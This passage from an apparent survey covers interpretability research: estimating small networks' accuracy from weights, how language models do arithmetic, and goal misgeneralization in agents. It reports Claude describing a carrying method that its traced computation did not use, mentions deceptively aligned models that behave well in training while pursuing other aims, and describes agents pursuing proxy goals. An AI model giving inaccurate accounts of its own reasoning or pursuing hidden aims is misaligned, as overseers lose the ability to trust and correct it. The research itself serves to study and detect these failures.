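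Later work extends the approach to other parts of networks. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the ReLU layer in networks trained on modular addition. They interpret the layer as approximating an integral by a sum, and use this interpretation to bound the layer's behaviour in time proportional to the number of weights. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how a proof could, in principle, start from a crosscoder, a tool that describes several layers with a shared set of features.

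### Estimating accuracy without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) pursues the less strict goal of estimating a network's accuracy from its weights without running it on examples. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

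For example, when the input is two numbers, each pair is a point in a plane, and the correct answer changes at the line where the numbers are equal. For a network with ten weights, the researchers could calculate from the weights that the network's answer changes at a line tilted very slightly from the correct one. The network is wrong in the narrow wedges between the two lines, which cover about one part in 13,000 of the plane, close to the measured error rate. Estimating such a small rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of examples.

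ARC believes that it more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but it has not succeeded with one that has 432 weights and is 95.3% accurate. The researchers could describe what several of its 16 neurons do, such as storing the largest number so far. They could also build a network by hand that used similar features and was 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's remaining neurons were too densely connected to describe this way, and the researchers had no estimate of its accuracy that could compete with sampling. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still presented this level of understanding as a target that can be surprisingly hard to reach.

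The approach is appealing because it doesn't depend on finding the right test inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* argues that good estimates for frontier models should make it possible to catch deceptive alignment even if a model's behaviour looks harmless on every training input. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. However, the paper's methods apply to networks with random weights, which are very different from trained language models.

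### Prediction from shape alone

The measure of compressed activations in image classifiers, described earlier, gives useful forecasts without a known mechanism. Chou and colleagues derive it by treating the activations for each category as a cloud of points. For *P* categories, they calculate how many dimensions a random projection of the activations must keep for the clouds to remain separable at least half the time:

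*N* = *P* × *D* / (Ψ × (1 + 1/*R*²))

*D* is the effective dimension of the clouds, *R* is their effective radius, and Ψ is a quantity between 0 and 1 called utility. If there are two categories, *R* = 1 and Ψ = 0.5, then *N* = 2*D*, so reducing *D* from 20 to 10 reduces *N* from 40 to 20. A lower dimension therefore makes familiar categories easier to separate. But networks with a lower dimension tended to do worse on new categories, perhaps because their features had become too specialized. This would explain why ID accuracy can be a poor guide to performance on new categories.

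The forecast is about how useful a network's features will be when researchers train a new classifier on them. It gives no information about which images the network will get wrong or which rule it follows.

*Inside-Out* (2026) uses circuits to predict how well vision transformers will perform. One of its two measures helps select a network for new, unlabelled images, and the other tracks performance after deployment. They correlated with performance better than existing measures did, by an average of 11.0% and 45.3% respectively. Causal information can therefore help predict how whole networks will perform, as well as single answers.

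### Two different predictions

Huang, Tao and colleagues tested a different kind of prediction from the bracket study, so their results may not conflict with its finding that ablations gave a misleading picture of which heads would predict the nesting rule. Counterfactual simulation predicts whether one answer is correct by examining the model while it processes that question. The bracket study used only a network's behaviour on familiar strings to predict which rule the whole network would follow.

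Counterfactual simulation also assumes that the located mechanism gives the right answer whenever it operates normally. That was true in the price task, because a new currency sign doesn't change how to compare numbers. It would not be true of a bracket network that had learned the shortcut of comparing the totals of opening and closing brackets. Given "))((", this network would output true because the totals are equal, although the nesting rule gives false. Swaps would confirm that its usual mechanism was working, so the method would wrongly predict a correct answer.

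An interchange intervention could help identify the rule if it targeted a quantity that only one rule uses. Suppose researchers found where a bracket network represents whether the depth has fallen below zero. They could copy this value from a run on ")(((" into a run on "(())", leaving the totals of opening and closing brackets equal. A network that follows the nesting rule should change its answer to false, while one that only counts should still answer true. Both strings are of a familiar kind, so the test would not need inputs on which the rules disagree. But the swap would create a combination of internal values that never occurs on familiar strings, and the network might respond to it differently than to a real string such as "))((".

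## Do large language models calculate by rules or by shortcuts?

A language model trained on ordinary text learns some arithmetic. Addition is an algorithmic task, so researchers still know the right answer to every question. With small networks, they could also design the training data to fit a particular shortcut and check which examples it contained. Nobody designed ordinary text that way, and for some models, including Llama, outsiders can't check which sums were in the training text. A correct answer to 36 + 59 could come from memory, a general method or something in between.

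### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argued that large language models calculate by something between rules and shortcuts. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without training them further on arithmetic. Each question combined two numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Every number, including the answer, was a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer at once rather than digit by digit.

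To find the circuit, the researchers swapped activations between two questions, one component at a time, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads carried the numbers and the operation to the last position. Most of the computation there happened in the MLPs, the parts of the transformer layers that process each position separately. The basic units of an MLP are neurons.

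The researchers then tested the circuit alone by replacing everything outside it with average activations. On a scale from 0 (every component averaged) to 1 (the full model), the circuit reached 0.96. The scale measures how close the right answer's score comes to the highest score. Because the test used only questions that the model had answered correctly, the result describes how the models get sums right and does not measure their accuracy. In the later layers, the circuit needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%.

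Most of these neurons responded to recognizable patterns. A direct heuristic responds to a pattern in both numbers and raises the scores of the matching answers. For 226 − 68, one such neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. An indirect heuristic responds to a pattern in only one of the numbers, such as the first number being even. A pattern in one number isn't enough to suggest an answer, so the neuron often supplies a feature for later layers to use.

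No single neuron identifies 158. But if another neuron favoured results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would fit both neurons. A third neuron covering 140 to 160 would then leave only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics because the neurons add their contributions in no particular order.

The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one kind of heuristic. Switching off all the neurons matched to one kind lowered accuracy on the questions that heuristic applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other questions less. The loss was partial because several kinds of heuristic contribute to each answer. When they instead switched off neurons whose heuristics applied to each question, 25 per layer were enough to bring Pythia's accuracy close to zero.

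The account explains right answers better than wrong ones. A shortage of applicable heuristics does not seem to explain Llama3-8B's errors, because more heuristic neurons applied, on average, to 50 questions it got wrong than to 50 it got right. Their total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower on the questions it got wrong, but this small difference gives little basis for predicting which sums the model will get wrong.

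The researchers also examined saved copies of Pythia from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. Heuristics accounted for its accuracy throughout, and the final set developed gradually, without a late switch like the one in grokking.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B. They concluded that all three add by rotation, using a form of the Clock algorithm known from small networks. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

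In their account, the activations for a number *a* are a fixed blend of nine quantities:

*a*, together with cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that repeats every *T* numbers. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, and the one with period 2 represents whether the number is even. Because *a* grows steadily, it stretches the circles into a helix.

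To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted the helix version of the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations. It rose by 6.13 when they kept only the directions along which the activations varied most, using as many directions as the helix does, and by 3.09 when they used a polynomial. The helix did worse than those directions on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

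GPT-J adds numbers in several stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn the helix into an answer. Researchers also fitted a formula based on the helix to the inputs of 4,587 important neurons, about 1% of the total. Replacing the real inputs with the formula's values preserved roughly three-quarters of the performance.

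Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines, as the Clock algorithm requires. But any mechanism that found the right sum and stored it in the same format would also produce a helix for the sum, so finding that helix doesn't establish how the model calculated it. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. They suggest that Llama's different type of MLP may explain this, and that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods working together.

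### Are these rival explanations?

The two accounts overlap, because many of the heuristics are about remainders or ranges. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 responds to one point on the circle with period 10, and a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 responds to a stretch of the helix. McCracken and colleagues described the neurons of small addition networks in a similar way.

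The sum 36 + 59 shows why a model might combine precise and rough information. Suppose that each circle scores a candidate by the cosine of its angle from the right answer, 95, and that all four circles count equally:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 or 96 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
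| 90 or 100 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

On the circles with short periods, 95 is easy to distinguish from 94 and 96, but on the circle with period 100 the three nearly coincide. Only the circle with period 100 separates 95 from 85 and 105, and only weakly. All four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 share the same point on every circle, and the model needs the straight part of the helix to tell them apart.

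The remaining disagreement is about how the neurons produce the sum. A rotation should work for every pair of numbers, but a collection of separately memorized patterns might miss some. The best evidence so far is in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, where Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that carry out much of this step.

Researchers first studied how a large language model answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 to 8, the number for August, and then converts 14 to February. It does not rotate August by six places on a circle of twelve, although it represents months that way and could in principle do so. The researchers confirmed this by copying activations from one question to another. When they copied the part that represents the result from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14. Copying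 the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to make it output February.

The swaps into ordinary sums sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that problems about months never require the model to represent hundreds. The circles they found in this model have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on each circle.

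Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the same MLP lowered it only to 86%, and most of the new errors involved two large numbers. The researchers probably missed some neurons with long periods.

The neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and the same neurons work on sums, months, weekdays and hours. For questions about hours, one neuron in the period-5 group multiplies two signals. One is active if the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other if the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. Alone, this neuron looks like a heuristic for one kind of question, but the outputs of the whole group add up to an arrow that points to the right remainder on the circle, so together the neurons work like a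 general rule.

The model can build a rotation from the heuristics, so "rules or shortcuts" describes the choice poorly. In ordinary sums, however, none of the 28 neurons separates the two numbers as neatly as the period-5 neuron does with hours, and the researchers have traced these neurons in only one model.

### When a general circuit is enough

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a circuit gives reason to trust the model on new sums, as long as the circuit is still used and controls the output. The condition matters. On questions within one cycle, Llama-3.1-8B was right 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. Most errors came when the answer had to pass the end of the cycle, as with "two months after December".

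When the model named the wrong month, Feucht and colleagues copied its intermediate result into an ordinary sum. In 63% of these tests, the output showed that the model had added correctly, so it must have failed to convert the total into the right month. The addition circuit was general, but the conversion was less reliable, and tests of addition alone would not have exposed this weakness. Knowing the mechanism helps predict failures here, because only totals beyond the end of the cycle need converting. The researchers did not work out how the model converts them.

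The word "heuristic" can also mislead because papers define it differently. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines heuristics from the structure of the task, whereas Nikankin and colleagues identified them from what neurons respond to. Comparing 3 kilometres with 500 metres by the numbers alone gives the wrong answer, so that heuristic is a shortcut in the usual sense. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't give an answer on its own and can be part of a reliable method. The paper on quantities finds that a combination of heuristics describes the models' behaviour better than the alternatives it tested, but it doesn't rule out exact calculation and notes that one model may use both.

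### Addition in Claude

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar split in Anthropic's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, while another works out its last digit. The first gives a total near 92 and the second gives a last digit of 5, so the answer is 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

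The last digit comes from something like a memorized table of one-digit sums. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Anthropic's researchers also found this feature active in many kinds of text where nobody had written a sum, such as a table of astronomical measurements. The feature helped the model predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

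When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1, but the traced paths did not match this. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do the arithmetic without such instructions. A model's explanation after it answers is therefore weak evidence of how it computed the answer. The steps a model writes out before it answers are different, because it can use each written digit in the next step, as the small transformers with scratchpads did.

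Anthropic says that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. The two paths in Claude resemble the short and long circles in Llama, but researchers studied the two models with different methods, so the resemblance doesn't prove that both use the same mechanism.

### The same calculation in symbols, words and code

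A model that had learned a different shortcut for each way of writing a calculation should change its method when the form changes. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* by writing the same calculations in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on 2,520 multiplications varied widely with the form, from 65.3% in words to 75.4% in symbols and 96.9% in code.

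Even so, the model used many of the same neurons for all three forms. The researchers ranked the neurons in its later layers separately for each form and selected those that ranked highly every time. They then replaced the other neurons in those layers with their averages, leaving attention and the earlier layers intact. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved almost all of the correct answer's score. Two smaller Llama models showed the same overall pattern.

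The researchers then took calculations that the model got right in code or words but wrong in symbols, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of the failures occur because the shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a different circuit for each form.

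The copying experiment supports part of that conclusion. The neurons came from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could already read the answer from layer 19, so some of the copied activations may have carried the finished answer instead of repairing the calculation. The original fault could lie in earlier layers that interpret the question. The neurons' roles also varied, and only 30.6% belonged to exactly the same families of heuristics in all three forms, although the families overlapped considerably.

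These results, like those of Feucht and colleagues, are about Llama models from 2024. The 2026 studies explain older models more clearly, but they don't establish how newer ones calculate. They also cover only small numbers and answers that the model produces in one step. Nikankin and colleagues thought that better mathematics might require fundamental changes to training or architecture, but a heuristic mechanism in one of these models doesn't limit what a later model can do, especially one that can write out its working or run a program.

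### Changing an olympiad problem

For harder mathematics, nobody can list the neurons that a correct solution should use, but researchers can change a problem and see whether the model still solves it. A model that has only memorized the answer should fail when the numbers change.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition based on such changes. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a contest for AI systems. Entrants in the new competition receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change, and must predict whether the model will also solve the changed versions. This extends the question behind the bracket experiments and counterfactual simulation to models that write long solutions.

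The organizers turn each problem into a template with a program that calculates the answer, following GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 benchmark that did this for easier problems. One template describes a triangle with sides *BC*, *CA* and *AB* and asks for the length of a certain segment as a fraction *m*/*n*, with *m* + *n* as the final answer. With sides of 12, 14 and 4, the segment is 135/97 and the answer is 232. With sides of 10, 12 and 4, the segment is 650/497 and the answer is 1,147. The same steps solve both versions, but remembering the answer to one doesn't help with the other.

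Other changes leave the mathematics alone and alter the wording, rename the variables, add irrelevant information or introduce typing errors. There are also versions with no solution, for example because a necessary condition is missing. The organizers report these examples, each from a single problem:

| Model | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Different wording | 100% | 60% |
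| Gemini-3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | New names | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | No solution | 100% | 10% |

Štefánik and colleagues present these cases to show that the changes can mislead strong models, so the drops are not typical. The changes also test different abilities. A model that fails after names are changed probably relied on something irrelevant to the mathematics, while one that tries to solve an impossible problem may have used a good method on the original and assumed that the new version also had a solution.

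The drops also don't show the limits of current models, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1 Pro have more capable successors. By late 2026, the strongest AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. But success on hard problems doesn't reveal the mechanism either, since a proof that passes a computer check is correct however the model found it. The mechanism matters for predicting whether the model will succeed on the next problem, or on the same one in a different form.

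The proposal defines robustness in two inconsistent ways. According to its text, a model is robust if it solves all the changed versions, but under its formula, a model is fragile only if it fails on a majority. A model that solved six out of ten versions would be fragile by the text and robust by the formula. The organizers plan to leave out unclear cases, which should reduce the difference but also makes the test easier than judging every answer.

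The competition has 180 problems, 150 for training and 30 for testing. Half of the problems in each set have not appeared on the internet before. With at least eight models, the problems should give about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Entrants may use a model's weights, its activations or the probabilities of the words it produces.

The organizers tried two simple methods on an eight-billion-weight model that had ranked among the top three in AIMO. A probe on the model's activations at the last word of the input was right 58.37% of the time, with a reported margin of 7.5 points, which is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty as it wrote its solution reached 69.23%, with a margin of 10.13 points. A model may be less sure of an answer for many reasons, so a winning entry might use uncertainty to predict fragile answers well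 without revealing the mechanism behind them.

A method could also do well by recognizing the model. According to the AIMO Interpretability Challenge's website, the examples entrants use to develop methods include every type of model in the final test. If some models are usually robust and others usually fragile, a method could learn to tell them apart and ignore how a model solved a particular problem. In the bracket experiments, the training settings alone predicted a network's rule very well until researchers held back every network with the same settings. Štefánik and colleagues plan to report accuracy separately for each model and each type of change, which would help reveal whether a method relies on recognizing the model.

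## Is a learned shortcut a misgeneralized goal?

A system that fails on an unfamiliar input may have lost its abilities there (capability misgeneralization), or it may still have them but use them to pursue the wrong goal (goal misgeneralization). Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a three-dimensional world. During training, a bot that took the correct route sometimes accompanied the agent. The agent showed capability misgeneralization when the researchers turned its view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. It showed goal misgeneralization when they replaced the bot with one that took a wrong route. The agent skilfully followed this bot past the obstacles, even though the agent's input showed the penalties it was collecting.

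A bracket network that counts brackets instead of checking their nesting also makes consistent errors. Whether it has misgeneralized a goal depends on how "goal" is defined.

### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem for agents that learn from rewards. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if, after some part of its environment changes, it earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compared two kinds of explanation for the path τ that an agent takes. It may be pursuing some reward *R*, or it may be a "device" *d* that responds in a fixed way to what it observes. Averaging over the possible rewards and devices gives two probabilities:

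*p*<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*<sub>device</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

Here η is the plausibility of each reward or device before anyone has seen the path. The definition requires that the test reward be low and that *p*<sub>agent</sub> exceed *p*<sub>device</sub> on average over the agent's paths.

Langosco and colleagues checked this test on four kinds of path through a 20 × 20 grid. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation:

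| Kind of path | As an agent | As a device |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

Only the wandering path looks more like the behavior of a device than of an agent. For the path to the old location, the difference of 15.9 means that the agent explanation makes the path about eight million times more probable than the device explanation does. However, the researchers generated these paths from fixed recipes rather than taking them from trained networks, and the only possible goals were squares on the grid. They acknowledge that assigning plausibilities to goals is hard in general and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. For their video-game experiments, they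 simply proposed a goal that would explain what the agent did.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learned system. A model is capable of a task if it can be tuned to perform the task well, for example through brief extra training, with little work compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new situation is capable of the intended task but performs a different one. The model doesn't need an internal representation of the goal or a desire to pursue it. This definition is stricter in one respect than that of Langosco and colleagues, who don't require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal.

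### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the failure in modified versions of simple video games with computer-generated levels. One was CoinRun, the coin game described earlier, in which the agent learned to run to the right end of the level because the coin was there in all 100,000 training levels. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds and found that agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they were mostly touching it by accident. But Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than they would have if they had ignored it completely, which suggests that it had some influence on them.

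An agent that runs to the end could be moving right or heading for the end wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The network also has a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. But the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies, meaning substitute goals that fit the training levels.

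In a maze game, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was moved elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. It continued to rely on location even when training varied the cheese's position within a small region near the corner. In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. Choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape, which neither the reward nor the training levels had specified.

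In the third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Collecting keys, which had been a necessary step towards the reward, came to take priority over the reward itself.

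Shah and colleagues also give an arithmetic example. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, with ten dialogues that stood in for training data. In each dialogue, the computer asked for the values of the two unknowns in an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6 and then gave the answer. The prompt also stated that the computer gives the answer once all the values are known. The researchers then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 prompts for each number. With one or three unknowns, the model asked for the values it needed. With none, it tended to ask a needless question, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2, before giving the correct answer, 8.

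Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The model could still add, but it may only have copied the form of the dialogues, in which a question always came before an answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Four conditions

The definitions and examples suggest four conditions for a clear case of goal misgeneralization:

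- Success in training: the system does what its designers want on inputs like those in training.
- An open goal: the training data fit the intended goal and at least one other.
- Competence: on unfamiliar inputs, the system's behaviour is still skilled and consistent.
- An outcome: the behaviour leads to a particular result, and the system takes different actions when it needs them to reach that result.

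*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the open-goal condition as goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. In the paper's example, a model learns to label code as correct or incorrect from the judgements of an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training code. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" therefore have the same optimal policies on the training code. The two objectives differ on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

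Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method can produce any agent that is optimal in an ambiguous environment, it can produce one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. They don't prove how often this happens. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, as the experiments with depth and weight decay showed.

Agents can also learn the wrong goal when the training data contains evidence against it. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields made sense. In episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Apples had earned rewards in training and shields never had, but ignoring this difference had reduced the agents' reward only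 a little. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have the problem.

The table applies the four conditions to three networks from earlier sections and to the maze agent:

| System | Success in training | Open goal | Competence on unfamiliar inputs | Directed at an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized modular addition | only on pairs it has seen | yes | no | no |
| Copying the middle token | yes | yes | yes, at copying by position | not clearly |
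| Counting brackets | yes | yes | yes, at counting | not clearly |
| Going to the corner of a maze | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A network that has only memorized sums cannot add new pairs, so it has no competence to misdirect. The copying network still copies a token, but from the wrong place, and the bracket network still counts correctly.

To have a misgeneralized goal under Shah and colleagues' definition, the bracket network must also be capable of checking nesting. One-layer networks never learned to do this, so they may fail because they lack the ability. To test a deeper network that counts brackets, a researcher could train it further on a few inputs for which counting and checking nesting give different answers, and compare its progress with an untrained network's. If the counting network learned the nesting rule much faster, it would meet this requirement.

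The outcome condition is harder to apply to a classifier. The maze agent starts in different places and the walls change every time, so it has to take different routes to the same corner. This lets researchers separate where it is going from how it gets there. The bracket network produces only one answer, so its action and its result are the same thing, and no obstacle could reveal whether it would find another way to the result. Langosco and colleagues make a related point when they explain why they chose reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and its goal corresponds to the reward, whereas capabilities and goals are hard to separate in a classifier.

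Even for agents, this condition is a matter of degree. The CoinRun agent avoided enemies and obstacles but ran through the end wall without stopping. An agent that moved right and jumped over whatever was in the way out of habit would behave much like one pursuing a goal.

### Is a functional definition enough?

Shah and colleagues are willing to attribute goals to classifiers. They suggest that the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals can be seen as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting the hospital. By the same reasoning, a bracket network can have the goal of detecting equal totals. Friedl and colleagues also treat a single answer as a decision with a payoff in their definitions, and they intend their results to cover systems that aren't agents.

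The argument for this view is practical. A system affects its users through its behavior, and knowing which substitute task it performs is enough to predict its answers. For example, if we know that a bracket network only compares the number of opening and closing brackets, we can predict that it will label "))((" true without deciding whether it has a goal.

But a functional definition can easily include too much, because every network perfectly performs the task of giving the answers it gives. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a non-trivial task on which the system does nearly as well as possible. Detecting equal totals passes this test, because anyone can state the task without mentioning the network. Yet "answer true if the first symbol is an opening bracket" can also be stated that way, and it is difficult to see what calling this rule a goal adds.

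Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, is more sceptical, arguing that the examples so far conclusively show only behavioural goal misgeneralization, because observing behaviour can't establish which goal a system has learned, or whether it has one. Hadshar quotes an interview in which Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the paper by Shah and colleagues, said that such a system may be "just following the wrong heuristic". Hadshar adds that a wrong goal and a lack of capability can be hard to tell apart. For example, if a classifier learned to detect the rulers in photographs of tumours, its errors could be described either as pursuing the wrong goal of finding rulers or as lacking the ability to find cancer. But Hadshar also allows that the distinction may not matter, because a sufficiently capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned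 in practice.

The two views imply different behavior when circumstances change. An agent with the goal of reaching a corner should take another corridor if one is closed, while an agent following a fixed rule should respond as before, even when that no longer leads to the corner. The possible harm from a failure also differs. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. A network that counts brackets will give the same wrong label to "))((" however well it learns to count.

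The functional definition is therefore sufficient for studying which of several solutions training selects, and bracket counting is a clear example. But bracket counting is a poor model of the danger that got researchers interested in misgeneralized goals. That danger comes from systems that find new ways to reach an unintended result.

### Training on the worst levels

Experiments with agents can test both how a wrong goal arises and how to prevent it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* starts from standard training, which maximizes the average return, an agent's total reward with later rewards counting for less. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the true goal and the proxy call for different behaviour in only 1% of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible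 average may leave this agent unchanged. The paper proves a general version of this result.

Its remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. A second part of the training program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner has high regret exactly on the levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary will choose those levels more often. In the ideal case, an agent within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within 0.01 of the best possible return on any mixture of levels available to the adversary.

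The researchers tested this in three grid mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the keys and chests game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Standard training produced the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in the corner and keys and chests mazes and about 1% in the dish maze.

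One adversarial method stored levels with high regret and reused them, and the other also made edited copies of those levels. In the corner maze, both prevented the wrong goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. When the editing method used the exact best return for each level, it was highly robust in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

A graph algorithm calculated those exact returns, which is possible only because the best solution to such a maze is known. Without them, the adversary had to estimate the best return from the highest one the agent had achieved on the level. With these estimates, the editing method did worse than standard training in the chest maze, where agents rarely achieved a high return on distinguishing levels by chance. An adversary also can't select levels that never occur, so with no distinguishing levels, the method worked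 only if the edits could create them.

Exact labels would make regret just as easy to calculate for brackets. A network that counts brackets has the highest possible regret on "))((", so an adversary that could generate such strings would soon add them to the training data.

### What remains of earlier goals

Many AI systems are trained in several stages with different objectives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this affects an agent's later choices. They trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 trained first on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then placed each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, some with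 a new colour or new shapes, and ran 100 trials for each pair.

Training had never offered these agents a choice, so their choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing *A* over *B* depends only on the difference between their scores:

*P*(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(score *A* − score *B*)</sup>)

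The agent should choose an object that scores one point more than another about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. These predictions were right 89.73% of the time, so the choices were mostly coherent.

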